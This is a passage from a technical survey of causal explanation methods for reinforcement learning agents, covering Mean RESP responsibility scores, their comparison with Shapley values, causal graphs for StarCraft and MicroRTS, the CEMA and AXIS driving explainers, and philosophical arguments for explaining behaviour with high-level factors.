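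The collision risk and the exit also form a weak cause as a pair. The pair has a responsibility of 1 because removing both factors stops the move. But it isn't an actual cause, since each factor is already a weak cause by itself. An explanation restricted to actual causes would include both factors but wouldn't show that either alone was enough to cause the move.

### Mean RESP step by step

Responsibility doesn't reflect how many alternative values would change the action. If time to collision has ten possible values, it can have a responsibility of 1 whether the action changes for one of the other nine or for all of them. Mean RESP averages over the alternatives. It builds on RESP, a score that Bertossi and co-authors introduced in 2020 to explain the outputs of classifiers. The exact version works as follows:

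1. Choose a candidate set X. The procedure eventually goes through every combination of factors.
2. Choose a witness size β, starting with 0. Then choose a witness set W with β of the remaining factors, and values w for it.
3. Set W to these values and run the policy, then do the same with every subset of W. If the action changes in any of these runs, this witness setting earns nothing.
4. If the action survives, keep the witness values and give X each of its other values in turn. Count a flip whenever the policy picks a different action.
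5. Divide the flips by the number of values X can have, average over all witness settings of size β, and divide by 1 + β.

In symbols, the score at witness size β is

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{1+\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{t_\beta} \sum_{(W,\,w)} \frac{\text{flips}(X, W, w)}{|D(X)|}$$

where t_β is the number of witness settings tried and |D(X)| is the number of values X can have. Settings that fail step 3 add no flips but still count towards t_β. The procedure moves to a larger β only if the score is 0.

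For the empty lane, β = 0 gives a single witness setting, in which nothing changes. The factor has two values and its one alternative flips the action, so the score is 1/2. For the collision risk, β = 0 gives no flips. β = 1 gives four witness settings, because the procedure tries both values of the lane factor and both values of the exit factor, including the current ones. Only the "no exit" setting leaves the action unchanged and then produces a flip when the collision risk changes. The score is (1/2) ÷ 4 ÷ 2 = 1/16.

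| Factor | Smallest witness set | Responsibility | Mean RESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane empty | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collision near | exit | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Exit coming up | collision | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

Nashed and colleagues prove that a set of factors is a weak cause exactly when its Mean RESP score is above 0. The score is lower if the cause needs a larger witness set and higher if more of the alternative values change the action. The score doesn't show what the agent would have done instead, because it counts a change to any other action.

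### Choices that affect the scores

An implementer has to make several choices that affect the scores. One is whether to stop at the smallest witness size that works, as the 2022 version by Nashed and colleagues does. The 2025 text describes a total over all witness sizes, although its main pseudocode still stops early. In the car example, adding up all sizes raises the empty lane's score from 0.5 to 0.875. Another choice is whether to divide by the number of values X can have. Without this division, a factor with many values scores higher simply because it has more ways to change the action.

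A larger choice is between Halpern and Pearl's original and updated definitions of a weak cause. The updated definition, used above, requires the action to stay the same under every partial change to the witness set. The original requires this only for the full change.

Suppose another car changes lanes if its next exit is on the other side, or if it is in the left lane and that lane is closed ahead. Otherwise it stays in its lane. The car is in the right lane, its exit is on the right, and the left lane is open, so it stays. Under the original definition, the open left lane is a cause of the car staying, with a responsibility of 1/3. This is because if an analyst moves both the car and the exit to the left, the car still stays in its lane, but it crosses over if the analyst then closes the left lane. Under the updated definition, the open left lane is not a cause, because moving only the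 car to the left would already make it cross over.

The updated definition gives the more sensible answer here, but Nashed and colleagues see no clear reason from first principles to prefer any of these options. They implement both definitions and leave out a third that Halpern proposed in 2015.

### The repair robot

Four scenarios show what Mean RESP identifies as the causes of the robot's actions.

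| Scenario | Location | Location type | Steps before failure | Action | Causes and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5,1) | Repair | 5 | Repair | type 0.64 |
| 2 | (5,2) | Normal | 4 | Up | type 0.50, location 0.26 |
| 3 | (5,3) | Normal | 3 | Left | location 0.60, type 0.50 |
| 4 | (4,3) | Normal | 2 | Left | time to failure 0.85, location 0.68, type 0.60 |

In the first three scenarios, a repair gives the robot a reward of 2. The robot therefore repairs itself whenever it can, even with plenty of time left, and the time to failure does not cause any of its actions. In scenario 4, a repair carries a penalty of 1, and goal 2 has become attractive, with a reward of 90. But the robot has only two steps remaining and would break down at (4,5) if it headed straight for that goal. A repair point is at (3,3), one cell to the robot's left. The time to failure now has the highest score, so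 the explanation could be that the robot went left because it had two steps remaining before a failure.

The published score of 0.85 for the time to failure is higher than the procedure above allows. The time to failure has six possible values, and at most five of them can change the action, so its score could be at most 5/6, or about 0.83. The published scores presumably come from a different variant of the procedure, and their order is more informative than their size.

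The robot's state records x and y separately, but the analysis combines them into one factor, "location", with 54 possible values. This grouping is itself a choice of abstraction. The method can show that the robot's location mattered but not whether its row or column did, and regrouping the factors can change the scores.

In scenario 2, every flip that the method credits to the location type "normal" comes from a state that cannot occur, because (5,2) can never be a repair point. A reader told that the robot went up "because the ground was normal" may wrongly conclude that the ground there could have been different.

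Mean RESP can also score rewards and transition probabilities, but this requires a second causal model where the policy can change. Nashed and colleagues apply it to the same decision as in scenario 3, with the same state and rewards. Of the four goals' rewards, only goal 3's is a cause of going left. Goal 1's reward makes no difference because the robot plans to stop at (3,3) and collect the repair reward repeatedly, so it will never visit goal 1. If repairs instead carry a penalty of 1, goal 1's reward also becomes a cause. Seeing that goal 1's reward is missing from the causes could therefore alert a designer to a badly chosen reward, which the state factors alone would not reveal.

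### Sampling instead of trying everything

The computation required by the exact procedure grows exponentially with the number of factors. For a single candidate among N factors with D values each, every other factor is either outside the witness set or in it with one of D values, which gives (1 + D)^(N−1) witness settings. With ten values per factor, there are 11 settings for two factors and over 19 million for eight.

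Monte Carlo Mean RESP draws candidates, witness sets, witness values and alternative values at random instead of going through them all, so it also works for factors with continuous values, such as speed. It still checks every subset of each witness set it draws, so a score can rise above 0 only if the procedure has found a concrete case that meets the definition. Its false-positive rate is therefore zero relative to the definition and the policy, although the case it finds may be one that could never occur, such as a repair point at (5,2).

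Sampling can miss causes, however. Let ρ* be the true score of a cause and ε the probability that the procedure still hasn't detected it after n samples. Nashed and colleagues show that

$$\varepsilon \le (1 - \rho^*)^n$$

A cause's score is an average over samples, each of which contributes at most 1. At least a fraction ρ* of samples must therefore reveal a cause with score ρ*, so each sample misses it with probability at most 1 − ρ*. The probability of missing a cause in 100 samples is at most 0.6% if its score is 0.05, and at most 37% if its score is 0.01.

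Estimating a score takes many more samples than detecting a cause. With k other factors available as witnesses, the estimate ρ̂ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat\rho - \rho^*| \ge \sqrt{\epsilon\rho^*}\big) \le 2e^{-\epsilon n / 3k}$$

where ϵ sets the size of the error. For a cause with a true score of 0.5 and seven other factors, five samples are enough to detect it with a probability of about 97%. To guarantee with 95% probability that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true score, the formula requires almost 3,900. The bound is conservative, so fewer may do in practice.

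Nashed and colleagues illustrate the process with a classifier trained on US Congress voting records, which have 16 input features. For one classification, the two highest-scoring features were already correct after 10 samples, but two of the top five were wrong. After 95 samples, the top five matched those from the exact calculation. In tests on Lunar Lander, the simulated landing task, the estimated scores came close to the exact scores well before the ranking did. Factors with similar scores can keep swapping places, which matters if an explanation includes only the first two or three.

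### Run time

Nashed and colleagues also measured run times on Lunar Lander. In one test, they varied the number of factors that could count as causes from 2 to 8 and held the other factors constant. In another, they varied the number of values per factor from 2 to 20. They averaged each result over 60 trials on an ordinary laptop. For both definitions of a cause, the exact procedure's run time rose so steeply that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale, while the sampled version remained efficient as the problem grew.

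The test favored the exact procedure by using only single factors as candidates. With eight factors, there are 8 such candidates, compared with 255 possible sets. The test also favored the sampled version in how it measured finishing time. The researchers ran 10,000 samples for every problem and defined the finishing time as the last point at which the total error in the scores fell below 0.01. They could find that point only because they had the exact scores for comparison. Someone explaining a large system has no exact scores, so they would have to guess how many samples are enough. Nashed and colleagues regard automatic stopping rules as an open problem.

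Limiting the size of witness sets also saves time, but it misses weaker causes. If witness sets can contain at most two factors, the procedure can't detect causes that need three or more, which are the causes with a responsibility of 1/4 or less.

An analyst could also simplify the decision process before looking for causes. Nashed and colleagues say that Mean RESP could in theory run on an abstract version of an MDP, but they don't explore this in detail. If each of eight factors had three values instead of ten, for example, the number of witness settings for one candidate would fall from over 19 million to 16,384. But the procedure needs a single action for each abstract state. Suppose the abstract value "collision soon" covers both 1 and 2 seconds, and the car brakes at 1 second but changes lanes at 2. The analyst would then have to decide which action to assign to "collision soon", and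 that decision could change which causes the procedure finds.

### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values are a more common way to score a model's inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it together. Here the players are factors, and a factor's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the factors can be added.

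The two scores are closely related. Let x_p be the state after a change to the witness set, and x_m the state after X has changed as well. Let φ be 1 if the agent still takes its original action and 0 otherwise. If E stands for the average over random draws, then

$$\text{Shapley value} = E\big[\varphi(x_p) - \varphi(x_m)\big]$$

$$\text{Responsibility} = E\Big[\frac{\varphi(x_p)}{1+\beta}\,\big(\varphi(x_p) - \varphi(x_m)\big)\Big]$$

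The extra fraction reduces the weight of cases with many witnesses. It also removes all cases in which the witness change had already altered the action.

Negative contributions can cancel positive ones, so a factor that affects the action can have a Shapley value of 0. Suppose a car stays in its lane if its exit is on the same side and crosses over otherwise, and the left lane is always open. The only two factors are the car's lane and the side of its exit. The car starts on the same side as its exit, so it stays. Changing only its lane makes it cross over, which contributes 1 − 0 = 1. If the exit has already changed, the car would cross over, and changing its lane as well makes it stay, which contributes 0 − 1 = −1. The lane's Shapley value is the average, 0, and so is the exit's, even though changing either one alone would have made the car cross over. The responsibility score ignores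 the negative contribution, so the average in its formula is 1/2 for each factor.

Nashed and colleagues state that the Shapley value of a single factor is never lower than its responsibility. The lane example contradicts this. Their proof relies on the extra fraction being between 0 and 1, but they overlook that the difference multiplied by this fraction can be negative.

The researchers also compared the scores in practice, on 60 states from each of four environments: HighwayEnv (a driving simulator), Lunar Lander, Taxi (a grid world with a passenger to pick up) and Blackjack. The agents in the first two were neural networks, and those in the other two followed policies computed by value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. For each state, the researchers listed the top-ranked factors under each of three methods: the original definition of a cause, the updated definition and a Shapley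 method. The table shows how well the scores correlate and, in brackets, the average share of listed factors that changes between two methods. The shares are calculated from the published set differences, which count each replacement twice.

| Environment | Factors listed | Original and updated | Original and Shapley | Updated and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | 7 | 0.80 (14%) | 0.75 (19%) | 0.62 (20%) |
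| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.74 (10%) | 0.88 (10%) | 0.62 (14%) |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.39 (13%) | 0.71 (7%) | 0.41 (15%) |
| Blackjack | 1 | 0.66 (14%) | 0.60 (18%) | 0.68 (4%) |

Nashed and colleagues put the average difference at about 10 to 20%. In HighwayEnv, this means more than one of the seven listed factors typically changes between a causal method and the Shapley method. The two causal definitions also differ from each other about as much as they differ from Shapley values, so calling an explanation causal doesn't determine which factors it will contain. In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the original definition's scores correlate better with the Shapley values than with the updated definition's scores.

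Some of the disagreement may be sampling error, because the researchers used Mean RESP scores after 1,000 samples but found that the scores largely settled only after about 2,000. The comparison also cannot show which method is better, since nobody knows the correct list of factors for these agents.

### Changes in value and changes in action

Elizalde and colleagues' 2009 heuristic ranks factors by how much changing each one alters the agent's expected reward. It takes much less computation than searching through witness sets, but it can rank the factors in the wrong order.

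Suppose that on a dry road with an empty right lane, changing lanes is worth 10 to a car and staying in its lane is worth 4. If the road were wet, these values would be 2 and −4. The value of the state would fall by 8, from 10 to 2, but the car would still change lanes. If the right lane were occupied, changing lanes would be worth −5 and staying would still be worth 4, so the value of the state would fall by 6 and the car would stay in its lane. The heuristic of Elizalde and colleagues ranks the dry road above the empty lane as a reason for the lane change. Mean RESP gives the empty lane a positive score and gives the dry road a score of 0 if wet roads never alter the car's choice.

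Nashed and colleagues report that the two methods sometimes produce the same explanation, and that participants in a user study preferred the causal ones overall. But Mean RESP ignores how much is at stake. If changing lanes is worth 10 and staying is worth 9.9, almost any disadvantage to changing lanes will flip the action, and Mean RESP counts each flip as much as one that avoids a crash. Measuring the change in value would show that such a decision hardly mattered.

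## Causal explanations of behaviour over time

Mean RESP scores how strongly each factor of the current state affects an agent's choice of action, but it leaves out what the action leads to. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, players gather money, construct buildings and train armies. An agent may build a supply depot, which allows the player to have more soldiers. Someone who asks why the agent built it needs to hear about the soldiers and what they will do. An explainer has to link the factors of one moment to those of later moments to give that answer.

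### Chains drawn by hand

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, gave their StarCraft agent nine state factors. These include the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. Each arrow in their hand-drawn causal graph carries the action that makes the influence happen. The researchers call this an action influence model. For example, the number of soldiers depends on the depots and barracks only when the agent trains soldiers:

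$$\text{soldiers} = F_{\text{train}}(\text{depots}, \text{barracks})$$

A regression method learns F from the agent's recorded play, and each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

To explain an action, the method starts from the factor that the action changes and follows the arrows to the factors that bring reward. For the supply depot, the chain runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings. If a chain is long, the explanation includes only the factor that the action changes, the factors that bring reward, and the factors immediately before those.

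For a "why not" question, the method compares two chains. Suppose the agent has one depot and two barracks, and someone asks why it is building a depot instead of more barracks. The method uses its equations to simulate the best conditions for building barracks, which include three depots, and then reports the difference between the two cases. In the published example, the resulting explanation is that the agent prefers to build a depot in order to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This omits the most informative part, that the agent has one depot and would need three.

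The chain also depends on actions that the agent hasn't taken yet. A depot helps destroy enemy buildings only if the agent later trains soldiers and attacks with them. The method follows every arrow to a reward without checking whether the policy would take those actions.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict an agent's next action, assuming that a model that can't do this won't help a person either. The best version for each task was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft and between about 70% and 86% of the time in four simpler tasks. Its accuracy was only 57% in a walking task with continuous actions, which the method can't handle properly. The researchers don't compare these figures with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common action. In a study with 120 people, participants predicted the agent's actions better with these explanations than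 without any.

### Links learned from recorded play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Their method treats the current factors and the action as inputs, and the next values of the factors as outputs. It then tests each pair of an input u_i and an output v_j:

$$u_i \text{ causes } v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

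The symbol ⊥ with a stroke means "is not independent of", and u₋ᵢ stands for all the other inputs. The test is whether u_i still helps to predict v_j once all the other inputs are known.

Holding the other inputs constant matters because the policy itself creates correlations. If a spacecraft fires its engine whenever it is close to the ground, its height will correlate with its speed a moment later, even if only the engine affects the speed. If the test compares only cases with the same engine setting, the correlation disappears and the method draws no arrow from height to speed.

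One of the tasks is a StarCraft mini-game in which the agent must produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The game's interface has hundreds of variables, which is too many for this method, so the researchers chose six factors themselves: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money and the time. Adding one action variable gives seven inputs and six outputs, which requires 42 tests.

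The learned graph covers all actions. To find the links that matter for a particular action, the method uses a neural network to weight each input according to the action, then drops links with low weights. It then simulates the next few steps using the agent's own policy, which fills the gap in the earlier method. In one example, the method explains why the agent built supply depots by predicting that the depots will increase from 7 to 11, the barracks will then increase from 1 to 6, and the marines will increase from 0 to 6 after four steps. A short version of the explanation mentions only the marines.

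Yu and colleagues built a test environment with misleading correlations and a known causal structure. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and using the network's weights without the independence tests recovered 90.0%. In the marine game, the version without tests produced claims, for example, that the number of supply depots naturally grows over time.

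The learned graph for the marine game has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money. The researchers attribute this to the agent rarely having tried building more workers, which left too little evidence of the effect in its records. A reader who doesn't know the game therefore can't tell whether a missing arrow means that one factor doesn't affect another or that the agent's records contain too little evidence of the effect.

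### Effects between unit counts

In both methods, each link belongs to a single agent's action. This works poorly in a game where a player gives orders to many units at once, because a change on the map may result from a dozen simultaneous actions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) therefore leaves actions out of its strategy graphs and estimates how the factors affect each other.

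They study MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16 by 16 grid. Each cell has 27 values that record the unit's type, owner, health, carried resources and current action, so the raw state has 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 values. Experts on the game proposed a much shorter description, which counts the units of each type on each side, such as blue barracks or red Heavies (a strong type of soldier). Simple fixed functions compute these counts from the grid. The counts leave out the units' positions and health, so three soldiers near the enemy's base count the same as three near their own.

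Zhang and colleagues also describe a procedure for choosing factors as a group. Experts watch selected clips and propose factors independently, debate their disagreements using the same clips, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. If two experts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 accept a factor and one with a confidence of 0.5 rejects it, its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Using a group reduces the risk of missing an important factor because one researcher overlooked it, but the experts must still find a factor understandable and worth including.

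**Estimating an effect.** The method works through ordered pairs of counts. To find the effect of blue barracks on blue Lights (a faster, cheaper soldier in many games of this kind), it trains a model f to predict the next change in the number of Lights from the number of barracks and the other counts, x. The effect is the difference between two predictions:

$$\tau(x) = f(1, x) - f(0, x)$$

The counts are standardised, so 0 means the average number of barracks and 1 means one standard deviation above average. If f predicts an increase of 0.1 Lights in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the effect is 0.3.

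The model is a sum of many regression trees, which are decision trees that predict a number. The method samples many versions of this sum to measure its uncertainty, and it draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the resulting estimates fall on the same side of zero. The full graph summarises whole games, while a local graph repeats the estimate for a single state and gives each arrow a weight. The graph itself is the explanation, and for one state it shows that more blue barracks lead to more blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and that these lead to fewer red Heavies.

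When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for drawing an arrow from a 90% to a 95% interval, five arrows disappeared from their example graph. Two of them ran from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies, even though bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavies in the game. As in the marine game, a missing arrow is weak evidence of no effect.

**Quadratic growth.** With n factors there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so 14 factors require 182 models. Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of models. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use independence tests, whose computation can grow as n^(k+2), where k is the largest number of neighbours that any factor has in the graph. For 14 factors and five neighbours, this is about 105 million. In their largest experiment, their method took 0.5 seconds, while PC and FCI, two standard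 algorithms that use independence tests, took 20.9 and 7.4 seconds. The contrast doesn't apply to the method of Yu and colleagues, which also uses independence tests but needs only one for each pair of an input and an output, so its number of tests is also quadratic.

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph and predicted the action from the factors whose arrows point to it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

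| Environment | Factors | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL does best in three of the four environments, but these results are weak evidence about explanations that use unit counts. The researchers ran the tests with the environments' original state features, and they don't describe the 14 features of MicroRTS-Lite. They also removed every case in which the graph showed no cause for the action, although the method had failed to explain those cases. CausalXRL also had the advantage of adding up many trees, while the decision tree it was compared with was a single tree. The comparison lacks a sum of trees with access to all the features, which would have shown whether the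 causal graph contributed anything.

Zhang and colleagues asked eight people, who had each played strategy games for over seven years, multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answered correctly when given a local causal graph, and four did when given access to earlier states and Shapley-based feature scores instead. Each player answered under both conditions, so four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all four differences favoured the same condition.

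One of the published questions asks which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavies. This is close to asking which arrow leaves "red Heavy" in the graph, so a player may be able to answer correctly by reading the graph without understanding the agent. On average, players rated the local graphs 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand and 4.38 for containing enough information. The full graphs, which have no weights on their arrows, scored 4.50 and 3.75. One player at first found it contradictory that blue Heavies and blue Ranged units each reduced the other, but recognised a trade-off in what the agent produces after the experimenter clarified the graph. The researchers present the study as exploratory.

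### Confounders that an abstraction hides

A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. CausalXRL's estimates are causal only if the counts include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues assume they do, on the grounds that their data include all the relevant state variables. But the counts leave out most of the game state, and some of the omitted variables can be confounders.

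Suppose the blue agent builds Ranged units mainly when the red army is near the blue base. Red Heavies also die mainly there, because blue workers attack them. For simplicity, suppose the Ranged units never hit anything.

| Red army | Share of states | States with a Ranged unit | Red Heavies lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the base | 50% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Far away | 50% | 20% | 0 |

The red army is nearby in 80% of the states with a Ranged unit, so the average loss in those states is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 Heavies per step. It is nearby in 20% of the states without one, where the average loss is 0.1. A method that uses only the counts would estimate that a Ranged unit removes 0.3 Heavies per step, although the true effect is zero. If "red army near the base" were a factor, the method could compare states in which the army is equally close, and the difference would disappear.

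More data would only increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer. Testing predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because Ranged units predict losses in these games but don't cause them.

The raw state doesn't have this problem, because it records the position of every unit and both players can see all of it. The position of the red army becomes a hidden confounder only when the abstraction drops it. Whether the assumption of no hidden confounders holds therefore depends on which factors people have chosen, and a coarser description makes it harder to satisfy.

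Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. They added the time step to the training data because the model might otherwise link things that merely tend to happen at the same stage of a game. But time is only a rough substitute for the missing information, since armies can be in different places at the same time step in different games.

The published algorithm also leaves out a likely confounder. It predicts the change in the number of red Heavies from the other counts, but not from the current number of red Heavies. When there are more Heavies on the map, more can die. If the agent responds to Heavies by building Ranged units, the Ranged units will appear to cause some of the deaths. This could exaggerate the arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies, which the researchers use to illustrate the agent's strategy.

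Learning the graph with independence tests doesn't avoid the difficulty. Yu and colleagues prove that their test finds the right arrows, but the proof assumes that the inputs make up the full state and that the outputs are independent of each other given those inputs. The test holds "all other inputs" constant, but this covers only the inputs that someone included. The researchers reduced hundreds of StarCraft variables to six, so their inputs may not make up the full state.

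One remedy is to add the missing factor, if someone thinks of it, and another is to experiment. In a game, a researcher can add a Ranged unit to randomly chosen states, continue the game from there, and compare the results with those from the same states without the unit. Zhang and colleagues once did something similar by simulating an extra blue Heavy, which then destroyed a red one. Many such trials could test an arrow directly, although the researcher would still have to decide where on the map to put each new unit.

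### Simulating other ways the traffic could have gone

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system for explaining the decisions of automated cars in situations where several road users react to each other. CEMA generates its data by simulation instead of learning from recordings. It needs no causal graph, but it needs a model that can simulate how the traffic may continue. In the paper's tests, this model comes from the car's own planner, which predicts where the other vehicles are going and searches for a good sequence of manoeuvres.

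Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA proceeds as follows:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible continuations. In each one, it draws destinations and paths for the other vehicles at random from the predictions, and the planner decides what the car does.
3. It records whether the car changed lanes in each continuation.
4. It compares the continuations with a lane change to those without one.

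The comparison yields two kinds of reason. For reasons of purpose, CEMA takes the average of each part of the car's reward, such as travel time, acceleration or collisions, and subtracts:

$$w = E[r \mid \text{lane change}] - E[r \mid \text{no lane change}]$$

If the car takes 20 seconds to reach its goal with a lane change and 26 seconds without one, the difference in travel time is −6 seconds. CEMA ranks the parts of the reward by the size of their differences. Since this ranking compares seconds with accelerations and collisions, the order depends on how the designers scaled each part.

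To find reasons that involve other vehicles, CEMA describes each simulated path with yes-or-no features that the researchers chose. These features show whether a vehicle speeds up, slows down or stops, whether it is faster or slower than the automated car, and which manoeuvre takes up most of its path. A logistic regression then predicts from these features whether the lane change happens, and the features with the largest weights become the reasons. CEMA does this separately for the periods before and after the lane change starts, because a feature that makes the lane change more likely in one period and less likely in the other could otherwise seem to have no effect.

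Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated driving situations for which experts had already written explanations. In one, another vehicle cuts in front of the autonomous car and slows down to turn right. When asked why the car will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will shorten the time to the goal. When asked why it will shorten the time, CEMA answers that the other vehicle will be slower, and when asked why again, that the vehicle will slow down and turn right. The other situations involve a junction, a roundabout, and a driver who stops to let the car merge. CEMA's reasons agreed with the experts' in all four situations.

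The reasons also held up when the researchers changed the conditions:

- With between 5 and 100 simulations, CEMA identified the same main causes, though with less confidence when it had few.
- When the researchers made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour gradually less accurate, until every option was about equally likely, the weights fluctuated around the same values.
- With 20 vehicles in the lane-change situation, there were 180 features, most of which had no influence on the car. CEMA still found the original causes.

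These results show that the ranking is stable, but not that each feature is a cause. Some features describe what happens during or after the lane change. "The other vehicle is slower than the car" depends on the speed of both, and the car may be faster because it changed lanes. In that case, the feature predicts the lane change partly because it results from it. Features can also share a cause. A vehicle that is going to turn right will both slow down and turn, and the regression divides the importance between those two features. CEMA's random draws avoid some of the confounding that affects recorded games, but they vary where the other vehicles go, not each feature separately. In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as good explanations written by other people.

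### Letting a language model choose what to change

AXIS, the successor to CEMA, lets a language model choose which simulations to run (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one carry out a named manoeuvre at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, it receives the result as text and drafts an explanation, for up to ten rounds. To explain a lane change, it might remove the vehicle that cut in and check whether the car still changes lanes. This intervenes on one vehicle, whereas CEMA looks for patterns across random variations.

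The researchers also tested which descriptions of the traffic the language model should receive. They tested two language models in three situations and used Shapley values to measure how much each type of description contributed to the quality of the explanations. A separate language model scored quality by comparing each explanation with one written by an expert. Named manoeuvres, such as "change left", helped both of the tested models. The larger model also benefited from positions and speeds, and the smaller one from the vehicles' accelerations and steering.

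Across ten situations and five language models, AXIS raised the average correctness score by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, compared with the same models without simulations. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the best-scoring explanation from all of AXIS's rounds, while the models without simulations had only one attempt.

AXIS had trouble when other drivers behaved irrationally or when a vehicle was out of sight. The language models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never requested a simulation of a driver breaking them. The explanation leaves out any cause the models don't vary, even if the simulator could have tested it.

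## Why explanations use factors rather than raw inputs

The explanation methods described so far start from a list of factors, and they can't find a cause that isn't on it. Raw inputs would avoid this problem because they contain everything the agent receives. Researchers give four main arguments for using factors anyway: a single raw value has very little responsibility for a decision, a cause should contain no more detail than its effect requires, changing single pixels produces images the agent would never encounter, and people want only a few causes. All four arguments have exceptions, and some faults in an agent are visible only in its raw inputs.

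### Diluted causes

Suppose a car's laser scanner (lidar) divides the road ahead into ten cells, and the car brakes if at least three of them return a signal. A truck is in front, so all ten do. Switching off one cell changes nothing, because nine still return a signal. An analyst has to switch off seven cells, leaving three, before switching off one more stops the car from braking. Each cell's smallest witness set therefore has seven members, so its responsibility is 1/(1 + 7) = 1/8.

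The analyst could instead look for groups of cells that change the decision together. The car brakes unless at most two cells return a signal, so the smallest such groups contain eight cells. There are 45 of these groups, and nothing about the situation makes one a better explanation than another. In general, if all n cells return a signal and the car needs k of them to brake, then

$$\text{responsibility of one cell} = \frac{1}{n-k+1}, \qquad \text{number of smallest groups} = \binom{n}{n-k+1}$$

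With 1,000 cells and the same threshold of three, each cell has a responsibility of 1/998, and there are 499,500 groups.

Mean RESP dilutes the causes' scores further because it averages over witness settings that don't work. Any seven of the other cells can be set in 128 ways, and the candidate cell matters only when all seven are switched off. The candidate's score is therefore 1/128 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/2,048. Under the bound given earlier, the chance that the sampled version of the method misses a cause with such a low score in 1,000 samples could be as high as 61%.

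Now let the factor "obstacle ahead" be true whenever at least three cells return a signal. Changing it to false always stops the car from braking, so its responsibility is 1 and its Mean RESP score is 1/2, which is 1,024 times the score of a single cell.

Each cell's low score is correct because the car would have braked even without that cell. The factor scores higher because it groups the raw values exactly as the policy does. If a designer had set the factor's threshold at five cells, "no obstacle" would cover zero to four signals, and the car would still brake at three or four. The factor's score would then depend on which of these cases the analyst chose to represent "no obstacle".

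Dilution also depends on the situation. If a post covers exactly three cells, switching off any one of them stops the car from braking, so each cell has a responsibility of 1. "Obstacle ahead" has the same value for the post as for the truck, so it doesn't show how close the car came to not braking for the post.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. The factor "the car is in a state in which it brakes" has a responsibility of 1 every time the car brakes, but it doesn't explain why the car brakes. We need some other standard to rule out such factors, and philosophers have tried to supply one.

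### Causes that fit their effects

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at any shade of red, and at nothing else, pecks at a scarlet target. Most people would say that the target being red explains the peck better than the target being scarlet.

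*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) gives Yablo's two conditions for a cause to be proportional to its effect. First, the effect would not have happened if something more general had been present without the cause. Second, the effect would still have happened if the cause had been present in a different specific form. Suppose a pigeon that pecks only at red targets, whatever their shade, pecks at a scarlet one. Red meets both conditions, because the pigeon ignores coloured targets that aren't red and pecks at red targets that aren't scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a target of another shade of red.

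Hilary Putnam made a similar point in the 1970s with a peg and a board. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through a square hole an inch wide, but not through a round hole an inch across. The shapes and the rigidity of the materials explain this. A description of every particle in the peg would contain the same information, along with a huge amount of irrelevant detail, because a peg of any other rigid material would behave the same way.

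"Obstacle ahead" is like the red colour and the rigid peg, while the list of ten lidar signals is like the shade or the particles. But using factors doesn't guarantee the right amount of detail. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* compares the claim that a 32-pound picture fell off a wall because it weighed 32 pounds with the claim that it fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. Similarly, the sentence about the lane change cited a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the car would have changed lanes at anything under 4 seconds, "less than 4 seconds" would have been the more proportional cause.

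### The problem of artificial factors

In 2010, Woodward turned Yablo's idea into a rule for choosing variables. The rule is that an explanation should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and each alternative value of the cause should correspond to a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this rule doesn't favour factors like "red". The table shows her variables for the pigeon next to equivalents for a braking car.

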